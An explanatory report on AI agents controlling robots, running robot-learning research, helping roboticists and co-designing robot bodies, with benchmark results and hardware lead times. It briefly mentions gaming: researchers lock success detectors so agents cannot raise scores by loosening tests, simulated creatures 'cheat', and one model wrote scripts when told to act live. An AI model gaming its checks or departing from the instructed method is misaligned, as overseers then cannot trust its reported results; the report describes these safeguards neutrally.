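| Task | GPT-6 Astra, program | GPT-6 Astra, live | Fable 5.1, program | Fable 5.1, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana into bowl | 50% | 80% | 70% | 100% |
| Push the T | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cup upright | 50% | 100% | 70% | 20% |
| Block stacking | 17% | 60% | 71% | 52% |
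| Spell "SEAR" | 30% | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| Average | 41.4% | 88.0% | 70.2% | 66.4% |

Partial success earns half credit, and block stacking is scored by tower height. GPT-6 Astra chose its commands one at a time, and in at least 9 of its 25 live episodes it used a new image to find and correct a mistake. Fable 5.1 wrote scripts even when it was supposed to act live, and those scripts issued 99 percent of its commands. Each live score is based on one practice run and five test scenes per task, half as many scenes as for the programs, so the averages are more informative than the individual rows.

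The median episode under live control took 12.8 minutes, compared with 3.8 for a finished program. A person could do most of these tasks by hand in about a minute. A robot that took 12.8 minutes per task and replaced a $30-an-hour worker would do a little over $2 worth of work an hour, before subtracting the cost of model calls.

GPT-6 Astra's practice records show that it was also competent but slow. While practising live on the banana, the T and the cup, it succeeded in all ten recorded attempts at each task. Ten successes took it between four and ten hours, including resets and experiments.

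A program can be much faster once it exists. On a separate robot hand with 22 joints, Fable 5.1 learned within two and a half hours to type random digits on a number pad at over five keys a second. It then typed the first 100 digits of π three times, with one mistake in total. This is much easier than picking up loose objects at the same speed, because the keys stay in the same place. But few human pilots could match this performance through a teleoperated hand.

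### How far the argument holds

None of these models can do every remote job, so their failures do not refute Binder, who says current systems are not close to that level. The commenter's argument also concerns an AI far beyond today's. But these models write software well and still often drop keys and tip robots over, which is evidence against assuming that robot control comes automatically with other remote skills.

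The argument already looks fairly good for slow, error-tolerant tasks. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, reached 88 percent after hours of practice on a robot it had only just started using. A fair comparison would give human pilots the same arms, cameras and practice time. They might also find it hard to stack blocks through a link without force feedback.

A model that needs seconds to make each decision is too slow to control fast movements directly, so it has to write a program or train a policy to do so. If models became several hundred times faster, they might balance a robot live. For now, this changes the argument's conclusion, because some robotics research is still necessary, but the AI may be able to do it in a few hours for each task. The football players did this in simulation, where a fall causes no damage. Projects such as ENPIRE, in which coding agents train policies on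 physical robots, and RLE-Bench, which tests agents as robot-learning engineers, examine that ability more directly.

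## AI agents carrying out robot-learning research

A robot-learning laboratory improves a policy by going through the same cycle many times. If the robot has to push pins into holes, one round might look like this:

1. A researcher suspects a cause of failure, for instance that training has pulled the policy too far from the human demonstrations.
2. The researcher changes the training code to correct it.
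3. A computer trains a new policy.
4. The robot tries the policy on real pins, perhaps 50 times.
5. Between attempts, someone pulls the pin out and puts it back at the start.
6. The researcher goes through the recordings to find out why attempts failed, and comes up with the next idea.

Most robot-learning research happens on a computer, so a coding agent can take over that work. The physical trials and resets are more difficult, because an agent can run them only if the robot can't easily damage itself, a program can tell whether an attempt succeeded, and something puts the objects back. Otherwise the agent has to wait for a person after every attempt.

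In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) had coding agents run the cycle on physical robots. The team, from Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon University and Berkeley, built eight identical stations, each with two robot arms, several cameras, a computer and its own agent. People help prepare the robots for a task, and then the agents work alone.

### Preparing robots for unattended research

The preparation starts with setting limits on where and how the arms can move. If a policy breaks a limit, the attempt counts as a failure and the robot resets. The gripper also caps its own force, so a misaligned pin stalls the robot instead of breaking something.

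The next step is to build a program that detects success. A person records a few minutes of good and bad attempts and specifies how accurate and fast the detector must be, and an agent then writes and tunes the program. The detector for pins combines the camera's view of the pin and the hole with the gripper's height and the force on the gripper. The detector for threading a zip tie checks two camera views, because from a single angle the strap can seem to pass through the head when it doesn't.

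The agents also write a reset program, using ready-made tools for finding objects and planning movements. For pin insertion, the program picks up a pin and holds it over the hole, so every attempt begins just before the hard part. This saves a lot of time, but it means the trained policy only has to do the insertion.

People review these programs and the agents improve them. Xiao and colleagues then lock them so that an agent can't raise its score by loosening the test. A faulty detector can ruin all research that depends on it, as happened in one SEAR run.

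### Learning to insert pins

For pin insertion, the agents' goal is 50 successes in a row. They receive the training code and may change it. They read papers, propose a change, train a policy, run it on the robot and study the videos and logs. They tried imitation learning from demonstrations, imitation learning from both demonstrations and the robot's own attempts, and several forms of reinforcement learning.

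The record of one run by a team of agents lists at least 76 ideas, a few of which produced most of the progress. The most valuable, a penalty that keeps the policy close to the demonstrations during reinforcement learning, raised the team's average success rate by 10.8 percentage points. Later ideas, such as changing how many examples the network processes at once, added about one point each.

The agents reached 99 percent success on pin insertion, on cutting a zip tie, and on Push-T, in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. But Xiao and colleagues count a run as successful if the robot completes the task within eight tries. If the tries were independent, a policy that succeeded on 44 percent of single tries would reach 99 percent within eight. They aren't independent, because the robot can respond to its last failure, and the researchers argue that recovering from mistakes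 is part of being reliable. That is fair for pin insertion, where a missed attempt does no damage, but not for tasks such as carrying full glasses, where a failure can't be undone.

Fifty successes in a row are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 94 percent. The precision of the task is also hard to judge, because the paper gives 4 millimetres as both the diameter of the holes and the clearance around the pin. If 4 millimetres is the clearance, the task is much easier.

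Push-T shows how much harder a task can be on physical robots than in simulation. The researchers tested three agents, which used GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6. All three solved a simulated version by writing control programs, Kimi in about four hours and the other two in about two. On the physical robots, two of the three failed. Friction and the block's movement varied between trials and between robots, so a change that helped once might not help again. For later tasks, the researchers encouraged the agents to combine hand-written programs with trained networks.

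Lessons from one task could help agents with the next. After the pin experiments, agents wrote a summary of what had worked, and new agents used it to learn to seat a graphics card in a computer's motherboard. The new agents got only the summary, without the old data or trained policies, and still achieved a high success rate.

### What eight robots added

When several stations work on the same task, each agent tests its own ideas and shares its code with the others, who can copy whatever works. This shortened the research considerably:

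| Task | Time with one robot | Time with eight robots | Total robot time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | About 5 hours | About 2 hours | Rose from 5 to 16 robot-hours |
| Pin insertion | Over 1.5 hours | About 40 minutes | Rose from about 1.5 to 5.3 robot-hours |

Eight times as many robots made the research only two to two and a half times as fast. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because an agent can't build on a discovery before another agent has made it. Xiao and colleagues also found that robot utilisation, the fraction of research time in which a robot is running an experiment, fell as the fleet grew because agents spent more time reading and summarising each other's work.

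The agents also used many tokens reading each other's work. Token use per minute grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents up to four, but rose sharply at eight. One likely reason is that four agents who all read each other's work form 12 reader-writer pairs, while eight form 56. The total number of tokens needed to get a working policy therefore grew much faster than the research time shrank.

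The idle robots matter more for the forecasts than the tokens do, since the argument depends on AI labour being abundant. A robot also stands idle while its agent reads logs, writes code or waits for the language model to respond. Faster models would shorten this idle time, so they could speed up research without more robots. Once the robots were always busy, however, only more robots or more informative trials would speed it up further.

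### Practice with fewer resets

A reset program has to deal with whatever mess a failed attempt leaves. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Find Something You Can't Do* that this can be harder than the task. Their system, FIND, therefore leaves the objects where they are and looks for another task to practise.

The robot arm has eight tasks that form four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer, or hanging a mug on a stand and taking it off. A general AI model looks at the table and works out which tasks are possible. The system then picks one of these with a probability proportional to its recent failure rate. If the robot has been closing the drawer successfully 90 percent of the time but hanging the mug only 50 percent of the time, it is five times as likely to practise hanging the mug. The AI model compares photographs taken before and after each attempt to decide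 whether it succeeded. In a separate test, the chosen model's verdicts matched those of human judges on all 100 pairs of photographs.

The average success rate rose from 55 to 71.9 percent. In one typical run, the robot made 456 attempts in six hours, and a person had to step in 30 times, mostly because an object had fallen into an awkward position. The longest stretch without help lasted 48 minutes. If each intervention took one minute, one person could look after about a dozen such robots, which is much less work than resetting every attempt by hand. But the method works only for tasks that undo each other, which rules out tasks like chopping onions.

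*RESET* (2026) objects that learning on physical robots puts hours of wear on them and requires a new reset mechanism and success check for each set-up. Like *SimEX*, it relies on simulation for trial and error. Its system first checks the simulation against one real demonstration.

### Testing agents as robot-learning engineers

ENPIRE covers one part of a roboticist's job. *RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sets coding agents 51 simulated tasks from four areas of robotics engineering. The tasks include operating a robot, training policies, interpreting sensor data and designing mechanical parts. The study covered 11 combinations of a model and a coding tool. Agents typically had two to nine hours per task, and a separate program tested their work under conditions the agents had not seen.

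The scores below run from 0 to 100. They combine many different measures, so they are not success rates.

| Area | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Lowest of the 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive control | 82.3 | 67.1 | 50.8 | 21.7 | 7.3 |
| Policy learning | 71.4 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 60.8 | 20.3 |
| Perception and estimation | 82.0 | 64.7 | 38.6 | 30.7 | 4.9 |
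| Mechanical design | 57.9 | 52.7 | 54.2 | 42.4 | 30.2 |
| Overall | 73.4 | 64.0 | 53.4 | 38.9 | 16.3 |

The best models lead by a wide margin at interpreting camera images and acting on them. Scores are much closer in policy learning, which resembles ordinary machine-learning engineering. DeepSeek's model came within about 11 points of the leaders in policy learning, although it cost an average of 40 cents per run across the benchmark, compared with $39 for GPT-6 Astra.

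In one group of policy-learning tasks, agents had four hours and one graphics processor to train a simulated humanoid to copy a 20-second recording of a person dancing, fighting, running, sprinting, or falling and getting up. With GPT-6 Astra's policies, the robot's body deviated from the recorded movement by an average of 3.3 centimetres. This is a solid result for simulation because the tests used different physics settings, sensor noise, delays and pushes.

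In another group, agents had to design and train a small vision-language-action model. They could request practice tests during development, and in 29 of 36 sessions the submitted policy beat the first version the agent tested. Final scores were within 5 points of practice scores when the final test resembled the practice tests. But when it added disturbances the agents had never seen, scores fell 19 points below practice scores on one set of tasks and 41 on another. Several agents prepared by inventing disturbances, but none eliminated the drop.

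No model consistently made sound mechanical decisions. In one task, agents had to design a wheeled base that could carry any of three robot arms. Most designs were structurally valid, but every model got zero credit for static stability, which depends on how close the base comes to tipping over when the arm reaches out with a load. The benchmark scores each design by its worst result across the three arms, so a base that was safe with two of them could still get zero. This standard is reasonable because an engineer would not want to sell a base that was unsafe with one of the arms it was designed to carry.

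### Research that stays in software

Agents can do much longer projects when they don't have to work with a physical robot. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, Khandelwal and Gupta (2026) had Claude work on a policy for walking a four-legged robot over rough ground. Claude ran more than 70 simulated experiments in 14 rounds on four graphics processors. The researchers set broad goals, such as tuning two learning methods, while Claude chose the experiments, edited the code, stopped runs that were going badly and decided what to try next.

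Much of the work was troubleshooting. The simulator kept freezing, and the agent first tried running fewer simulated robots, which only delayed the problem. It then varied the terrain and found that the simulator froze on ground with boxes and stairs but kept running on slopes and bumps. Switching to the easier terrain let the agent compare training methods properly, but it also meant that the robot no longer practised on stairs. Some runs in later rounds still froze, so the diagnosis was incomplete.

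Between the third round and the twelfth, the robot's error in following a commanded speed fell by about 30 percent. Two more rounds brought no improvement. In one of them, a change to the reward raised the total score from 153 to 174 but made the speed error worse, so an agent choosing by score alone would have picked the wrong policy. The researchers did not compare the agent with a human engineer or try the policy on a physical robot.

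Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the gains more clearly in *Late Autumn*. They asked agents to improve the program that assigns jobs and routes to 100 warehouse robots in a simulation based on a real site. In six separate campaigns, lasting 7 to 34 hours each, the agents increased the number of completed jobs by 22 to 60 percent. The gains held up on 20 random job sequences that the agents had not seen.

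In three campaigns, the agents noticed that robots were blocking each other in aisles one robot wide, and wrote a rule that lets a robot inside an aisle leave before others enter. Some other gains were easier to find. A faulty stopping test made the original planner give up after using less than 1 percent of its allowed computing time, and several agents improved on it simply by using more of that time.

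Most of the improvements also carried over to other conditions, including a different layout and a larger fleet. But when four-fifths of the jobs were outbound, most of the gain disappeared, and two of the six revised planners did worse than the original. Human reviewers also found faults that didn't show up in the scores. One planner could spend 0.88 seconds on a first calculation and then run for another full second, although the limit for both together was one second. The team plans to try reviewed versions on physical robots but has not done so yet.

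In all these projects, the agents mainly applied techniques people had already published. The warehouse agents rediscovered known traffic rules, the agent that trained the four-legged robot copied four reward terms from public code, and the penalty that helped ENPIRE most is a standard method. Such engineering takes up much of a roboticist's time, so automating it would be valuable. But the forecasts also depend on new methods that learn far more from each hour of data, and tuning one policy for one task is weak evidence that agents can invent such methods.

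### How much AI helps human roboticists

Even if AI can't yet do all of this research alone, it might make human researchers faster. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested this with eight employees, none of them robotics experts. The company randomly split them into two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude. Each team had one day to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with their own control program, and finally without human control.

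The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors, for which there were many conflicting instructions online. The team without Claude discarded the easiest method because of a false claim online, and the organisers eventually gave them a hint.

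The team without Claude was faster at some tasks, namely writing a control program and tracking the robot's position. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, partly because its members tried several approaches at once and got distracted. With only two teams, a single mistake could have a large effect on the result.

In a follow-up, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, let a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, do the programming alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop and approved its commands. On the four programming tasks that both human teams had finished, the times were:

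| Who did the work | Total time |
|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 minutes |
| People with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

This large change took less than a year and came from general improvements to the model, without any special effort on robotics. But the human times come from beginners, and the tasks did not include training a policy to control the legs. Claude also failed to fetch the ball. It could walk the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the goal, but it couldn't correct the ball's path well enough to get it there. People could do this by hand with some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that did it.

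*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026) reports a very different result for experienced engineers. The study took place at AKE Technologies, a German company that programs industrial robots. Four engineers with 7 to 14 years of experience did typical jobs such as adapting old code, finding errors and reversing a robot's path. Each worked half the day with an AI agent and half without. Eight weeks later, three of them did similar tasks with the conditions swapped.

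The engineers finished 4 of 21 tasks within the time limit with the agent, compared with 14 of 21 without it. Their team leader also rated the agent-assisted programs lower on average, though he knew which ones they were. The agent did as well as the engineers alone only on a very repetitive job, writing the movements between every pair of positions in a list.

Confidentiality rules partly explain this. Customer data had to stay on the company's own server, so the engineers used GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from 2025 that is much weaker than the leading models of 2026. The agent also could not see the simulated robot, which the engineers normally watch to check their work. When they asked it for tiny changes, such as adding a comma, it rewrote large parts of the program and sometimes undid correct work. Fares and Herbold expect better results with training, and the engineer who had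 used AI most was the only one to finish a task with the agent on the second day.

A third study, *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* (2026), tested 60 people on programming robots with diagrams that show what the robot should do next. People who used the full AI assistant did better than the assistant did alone.

None of these studies measures how much a leading model speeds up an experienced robot-learning researcher, which is the figure the forecasts depend on. The results suggest that AI helps most when people are using unfamiliar software and least when they already know the job well. They also suggest that any measured figure will soon be out of date. Claude halved a team's time in one experiment, and in another less than a year later it worked about 19 times faster than that team.

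### The work that remains

People chose the tasks in all of these projects. They wrote FIND's list of eight tasks and decided which ones each scene allowed. A capable AI could probably write such a list, but every new task also needs objects, a work area and a robot that can do it, so choosing a task creates physical work.

Building that equipment is the largest remaining job, and the published research times don't include it. The 40 minutes for pin insertion exclude the time people spent building eight stations and helping to prepare the reset and the success detector. If preparing a new task took 16 hours, cutting the training time from 90 minutes to 40 would shorten the whole project by only about 5 percent. Agents could speed up the software preparation, and that effort matters less if many policies use the same set-up. But a laboratory studying a thousand different household tasks would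 still need a lot of new equipment.

Somebody also has to keep the robots running. Xiao and colleagues designed the stations to fail and recover independently, so one broken arm doesn't stop the other seven, but they still thank five people for operating the fleet. The robots' tasks involve small objects on a table and take hours to learn, so the experiments show little about how often robots would need repairs in months of continuous research.

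Judging whether a result will transfer is the hardest of these tasks to hand over to an agent, because an agent can only improve what its tests measure. The policies in *RLE-Bench* lost up to 41 points when conditions changed, and the warehouse planners lost most of their advantage under a different mix of jobs. A person who knows the warehouse might have warned that the mix changes before holidays. An agent could learn this from the warehouse's records, but if nobody has recorded how a kitchen floor gets slippery or how customers overload a shelf, someone has to go and find out.

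## AI design of robot bodies

The agents in those projects mostly improved programs for robots that people had already designed. The forecasts also depend on better bodies, especially hands. *Toward Physical Recursive Self-Improvement* (2025), a position paper, argues that humanoid robots should keep improving their physical structure as well as their control. The founders writing in SoTA Letters doubt that robotics has such a feedback loop. They argue that better chips help engineers design the next chips, while a better robot only moves objects around and contributes nothing but data to the design of its successor. Their objection matters less if a separate AI designs the robots, because that AI can improve without waiting for better robots.

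### Why each body needs its own controller

Engineers usually settle on a body first and train a policy for it afterwards. Co-design means optimising the two together. Let b stand for the body's parameters, such as link lengths and gear ratios, and let J(b, π) be the performance of that body under policy π. The problem is then to choose b to maximise

J(b, π*(b))

where π*(b) is the policy that maximises J(b, π) for that particular body. This puts one optimisation inside another. The outer one picks a body and the inner one trains a controller for it.

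Suppose a four-legged robot weighs 8 kilograms without its knee motors. Each knee has a half-kilogram motor that produces 0.5 newton-metres of torque and turns at up to 300 radians a second. The complete robot weighs 10 kilograms, so when it stands on two legs, each leg carries about 50 newtons. If the lower leg is 20 centimetres long and leans so that the knee is 10 centimetres in front of the foot, the knee needs 50 × 0.1 = 5 newton-metres of torque. A gear ratio of 10 supplies this torque and gives the joint a top speed of 30 radians a second, so the foot can swing at up to 6 metres a second.

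A lower leg of 30 centimetres, leaning at the same angle, needs 7.5 newton-metres and a gear ratio of 15. Its foot still swings at 6 metres a second, so the longer leg can clear higher steps but is no faster. A motor twice as strong would double the speed to 12 metres a second if it weighed the same. If it weighs twice as much, the robot weighs 12 kilograms, the gear ratio has to be 6, and the speed is only 10. For knee motors of m kilograms each, the swing speed in metres a second is

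v = 30m / (2 + m)

so each further doubling of the motor brings a smaller percentage gain.

Suppose a search starts with the small motor, the short leg and a gear ratio of 15, and the robot has learned to walk with deeply bent knees, which takes 7.5 newton-metres of torque. Changing the ratio to 10 reduces the available torque to 5 newton-metres, and the robot collapses under the old policy. With straighter legs, the robot could walk with the new gears and would swing its feet 50 percent faster. A search that tests the new gears before retraining the policy would therefore reject the better design.

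*Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential* (Mertan and Cheney, 2025) found that three standard search algorithms regularly undervalued robots whose bodies had just changed. Mertan and Cheney simulated soft robots made of up to nine square blocks and trained controllers for all 1,305,840 usable bodies, so they knew roughly how good each body could become. They then ran the three algorithms on the same problem. All three undervalued changed bodies, so they sometimes stopped at one body when changing a single block would have improved it. This happened even with the algorithm that protects new bodies from early elimination, a technique from *Scalable Co-Optimization of Morphology and Control in Embodied Machines* (2017).

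Longer training for every body would help, but it takes a lot of computation. Short training is risky. Mertan and Cheney found that early scores did not predict the final ranking of the best bodies. *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* (2026) partly solved this problem by adapting the amount of training to each body, which matched the results of full training with up to 80 percent less computation. The reward also has to suit the body. In *RoboMoRe* (2025), a long-legged simulated robot did best by jumping, so a reward designed for another way of moving would have scored it too low.

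Co-design is worth the effort because changes to the body and the controller can reinforce each other. *Robust In-Hand Manipulation via Priors in Reinforcement Learning and Mechanical Design* (2026) tested a simulated hand that had to turn an object at least once without dropping it. The original hand succeeded 18.2 percent of the time. New fingertips alone raised this to 38.8 percent, a better training reward alone raised it to 40.8 percent, and the two together raised it to 71.0 percent.

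### Searching for a body

The oldest method is evolutionary search, which copies the best designs with random changes and discards the rest. Karl Sims used it in 1994 to create virtual creatures out of rigid blocks. The search varied the blocks, joints, sensors and control circuits together, and scored the creatures on swimming, walking, jumping or following a light. *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots* (Strgar, Matthews and colleagues, 2024) reports that it covered about 30,000 designs. The search ran on a Connection Machine CM-5, a supercomputer of the time, and produced creatures that moved well, but nobody built them. Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* also shows outtakes of creatures that found ways to cheat.

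A differentiable simulator computes how much a small change in each body parameter would raise or lower a robot's performance, so a design program can calculate improvements instead of trying random changes. *Efficient automatic design of robots* (Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues, 2023) applied this to a flat, soft robot with 64 holes and 64 patches of muscle. The program could adjust the position and size of each hole and the position of each muscle patch, 320 numbers in total. Each improvement took one simulation, whereas testing every number separately would have taken hundreds. In ten design attempts, which took under 30 seconds on a laptop, the program turned a shape that barely moved into a legged robot that travelled half its body length per second. The team then built this robot from silicone.

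The method was so fast partly because it didn't train a controller for each body. The muscles all pulsed in a fixed rhythm, without any sensors. Strgar and colleagues added controller training back, using evolutionary search to design the bodies and gradients to train each controller. They explored about 10 million designs on four Nvidia H100 chips and built one of them. But gradients are hard to use for designing ordinary robots, because a program can't add a fraction of a motor, gear or battery.

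Another way to save computation is to train one controller for many bodies. In *Accelerated co-design of robots through morphological pretraining*, Strgar and Kriegman (2025) trained a single network on over 10 million simulated soft bodies in 56 minutes, using eight H100s. On average, the robots covered 70 percent of the distance to a light. With the network fixed, evolving the bodies for 100 generations took 17 minutes and brought performance close to the maximum. However, the designs became more alike, because bodies that suited the shared controller crowded out the others. Retraining the controller briefly in every generation prevented this. Strgar and Kriegman built none of the designs, and remark that the field has made surprisingly little tangible progress since Sims, despite far faster computers.

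Most co-design research concerns locomotion, and *Co-design is powerful and not free* (2025) describes systematic work on manipulation as being at an early stage. In *House of Dextra* (2025), Fay, Djapri and colleagues used a shared controller to design hands that turn objects. They varied the palm, fingertips, joints, segment lengths and number of fingers. The search tested 2,000 designs in about six and a half hours, and its best hand turned objects at 3.3 radians a second in simulation after further training. With a controller that planned each movement afresh, the search took 20 hours and reached only 0.62 radians a second.

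Language models can use what people have written about machines to propose dimensions or write the program that draws a part. SoTA Letters compares the latter to asking a model for a logo as code. *PneuGen* (2026) had an AI agent design soft, air-powered grippers and compared it with two evolutionary methods given the same number of simulations. The better of the two, CMA-ES, had a hold rate of 88 percent on simple shapes, about the same as the agent's. On a standard set of household objects, CMA-ES's rate was 62 percent, and the agent's was significantly higher.

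A robot design can look right and still be mechanically unsound. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Language and Physics*, say language models often produce physically weak designs for robots with complicated contacts, so their system feeds simulator results back to the model in a structured form. *Task2Hand* (2026) uses physics and learning tests to reject weak designs, and a person sets the direction at key points. It produced a prototype hand with four fingers and 16 powered joints, specialised for rotating objects in both directions.

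### From a text prompt to a walking robot

*Text2Robot* (Ringel, Charlick and colleagues, 2024) turned a word such as "frog" into a physical robot. A 3D image generator drew a four-legged shape, and people discarded drawings that were lopsided or had the wrong number of legs. Software then cut the shape into a body and jointed legs, made room for eight motors and a battery, and varied the leg lengths and joint directions. An evolutionary search improved the design, training each candidate for a few minutes.

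The team says the process takes a day, but the longest searches would take 250 hours on a single processor (50 generations of 100 new robots, at three minutes per robot). The team printed four of the robots, and they walked, but they only replayed joint positions from the simulation and did not react to the ground.

In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) gave four OpenAI models a harder job. Each model received a picture of a gorilla, two tasks, the specifications of real motors and examples of how to assemble them, and had to design parts that a 3D printer could make. The researchers then ran 23 checks on every design.

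GPT-6 Astra passed 15 of the 23 checks, while the older models passed four to six. All four models failed the other eight, which covered the fit of parts that come out slightly too large or small, access for tools, screw connections, clearance at rest and in motion, accuracy in following the planned movements, the strength of load-bearing parts, and cable routing. Each model produced only one design, so luck may have affected the ranking, but it is unlikely to explain why every model failed the same eight checks. People corrected the remaining faults in GPT-6 Astra's design by hand, then printed and assembled it. The robot walked and waved using policies trained only in simulation.

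### Predicted and built performance

| Design | In simulation | When built |
|---|---|---|
| Matthews and colleagues' soft robot | Half a body length per second | Moved significantly further than a random design |
| Fay and colleagues' three-fingered hand | 3.4 seconds per turn | Typically 9 seconds per turn; turned 15 of 17 objects |
| Fay and colleagues' human-like hand | 8.6 seconds per turn | 13 and 25 seconds on two objects; turned 3 of 17 |
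| Li and colleagues' gorilla | Walked and waved | Walked and waved, after manual corrections |

The hands' simulated speeds were measured with the shared controller, without further training. Simulated and real performance differed greatly, but the simulation correctly predicted which hand was better, which is useful to a designer who mainly needs to know what to build next. The three-fingered hand's result is impressive for such a simple machine, because the physical hands had no cameras or touch sensors and had to turn new objects.

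Matthews and colleagues had to make their physical test match their simulator. They covered the robot and the floor in cornstarch to get the right friction, and put the robot between rails to keep it moving straight. The silicone and glue needed at least 2 hours and 40 minutes to cure, over 300 times as long as the design took.

*SimTO* (2026) designs soft grippers by simulating a gripper grasping an object, recording up to 61 contact forces, and using them to decide where the gripper needs material. Earlier methods typically used one to five forces chosen by an engineer. *SimTO-Robust* (2026), the successor to *SimTO*, designs grippers for varied objects and grasps. It tested each physical gripper on 30 grasps.

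| Gripper | First pick-and-place succeeded | Mean grasp score |
|---|---|---|
| SimTO, average of 10 designs | 67.3% | 3.27 |
| SimTO-Robust, average of 24 designs | 86.2% | 3.55 |
| Two rigid grippers | 70% each | 4.00 and 4.03 |
| Soft reference gripper | 29 of 30 | 3.67 |
| Best SimTO-Robust design | 30 of 30 | 4.87 |

The average automatic design got a lower grasp score than the rigid grippers, which rarely dropped an object once they held it. But a manufacturer could test many designs and sell only the best one. Testing 24 grippers 30 times each takes 720 grasps, or 12 hours at a minute per grasp. The manufacturer would need to test the winner again, because 30 successes in a row are consistent with a true success rate of about 90 percent.

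### What the objectives leave out

A search improves only what J measures, usually speed or success, and often over only a few simulated seconds. A robot that has to work every day needs other qualities too:

- **Wiring.** Cables need room to bend and twist through the full range of every joint. A body without cables in its model can have joints that would pinch or tear them.
- **Heat.** The heat in a motor's windings rises with the square of its torque, so holding a load with twice the torque produces four times the heat. A simulator that limits only the torque may approve a design that overheats in ten minutes.
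- **Wear and tolerances.** Half a degree of play in a joint moves the end of a 30-centimetre link by 2.6 millimetres, enough to miss a small hole.
- **Repair.** A compact leg may score well even if replacing its motor means taking the whole leg apart.
- **Available parts.** The larger motor in the earlier example needs a gear ratio of 6. If the supplier sells nothing below 10, the foot swings at 6 metres a second, no faster than with the small motor.

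Designers can add these qualities as penalties or limits, as Li and colleagues' checks partly do. Some limits are easy for an AI to include because manufacturers publish the data. Fay and colleagues searched only among hands made of standard motors and printable modules, which ensured that the results could be built but excluded new materials and other kinds of actuator. A penalty for wear is harder to set because designers have to guess the number until someone has run gearboxes long enough to wear them out.

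The score can also hide how much a body depends on its controller. *Beyond Task Reward* (2026) compares two simulated walkers whose scores differ by less than 0.2 percent. A buyer can't tell from the score alone which body would still walk under a much simpler controller.

General-purpose hands are also hard to design because the best hand depends on the task. In Fay and colleagues' simulations, three fingers were best for rotating objects, five for grasping them, and four or five with some thin or wedge-shaped fingertips for flipping them. A household robot needs a compromise between such designs, and somebody has to decide how much each task counts. Producing a specialised hand in a day is therefore weaker evidence for the forecasts than it first appears.

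### Changing the work to suit the robot

AI could instead redesign tools, products and workplaces so that simple bodies are good enough. Binder's drill bolted to a robot's arm is one example. In the language of co-design, the workplace w becomes another thing to choose, and the aim is to maximise

J(b, w, π*(b, w)) − C(w)

where C(w) is the cost of changing the workplace.

A small change to an object can greatly reduce the dexterity a robot needs to handle it. Xu and colleagues' simulated arms needed far less extra data to improve at inserting a peg when it fitted loosely, and a funnel around a tight hole could make the task more like inserting a loose peg. Product designers can also replace screws with clips that a two-fingered gripper can press together, although clips may make the product harder to repair.

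This approach also makes good use of what AI can already design. A factory doesn't need one hand for everything if it can print a gripper for each product and let the robot swap them. Simple machines still need competent engineering, and AI may not get it right. The wheeled bases in Ma and colleagues' benchmark all failed on stability.

A fixture's cost per job depends on how often it is used. A $1,000 fixture adds one cent to each job if a factory uses it 100,000 times, but $20 if a household uses it 50 times. AI could make the design almost free, but somebody would still have to make and install the fixture. A bigger obstacle is that robots often have to work on things that can't be redesigned to suit them. A new dishwasher can have a rack that fits a robot's gripper, but a plumbing robot has to work on pipes installed decades ago, often behind a cupboard, and a nursing robot has to work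 with patients' bodies as they are.

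## Hardware prototyping and component lead times

An AI might redesign a robot's elbow in an hour. To find out whether it is better, somebody has to get the parts, assemble them and run the joint for about as long as a customer would.

### From a drawing to a tested joint

Suppose a humanoid's elbow develops play after a few hundred hours of work, and its makers decide to fit a stronger gearbox. The revision goes through these stages:

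1. **Design.** Engineers choose a gearbox, redraw the housing around it, and check heat, clearance and cable routing.
2. **Ordering.** They buy the gearbox, bearings and sensors. A catalogue part may be on a shelf, but a supplier makes many precision parts only after receiving an order.
3. **Making.** A 3D printer can produce a plastic housing overnight, which is good enough to check the fit. A machine shop then cuts the real one from aluminium.
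4. **Assembly and debugging.** Technicians build the joint, calibrate its sensors and track down loose connectors and software faults.
5. **Endurance testing.** The joint lifts and lowers a weight, day and night, for weeks.
6. **Tooling.** For mass production, a toolmaker cuts steel moulds or dies, tries them out and corrects them. A mould can produce a housing in about a minute, but the mould itself usually takes weeks or months.

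In the example below, the gearbox takes 13 weeks, based on a Japanese manufacturer's order book, and the endurance test takes 12 weeks because it runs nonstop for 2,000 hours. The other durations are illustrative.

| Stage | Duration |
|---|---|
| Design | 2 weeks |
| Gearbox delivery, with the housing machined in the meantime | 13 weeks |
| Assembly and debugging | 1 week |
| Endurance test | 12 weeks |
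| Total before tooling | 28 weeks |

An AI that did the design work instantly would save two of the 28 weeks. Having a suitable gearbox in stock would save 11 weeks, because the team would then wait only for the housing, which might take two weeks.

Small parts can hold up a laboratory too. The robot-fleet founders writing in SoTA Letters describe a two-week wait for a replacement motor, which depended on the supplier restocking. Whole robots sometimes arrive sooner than a custom part. Robotics Center of Silicon Valley's *Humanoid Robot Supply Chain in 2026* (2026), a vendor's guide for buyers, gives lead times of four to eight weeks for a Unitree humanoid and 12 to 24 weeks for one from Fourier or a similar maker. It advises buyers to set aside 10 to 20 percent of the robot's price each year for spare parts.

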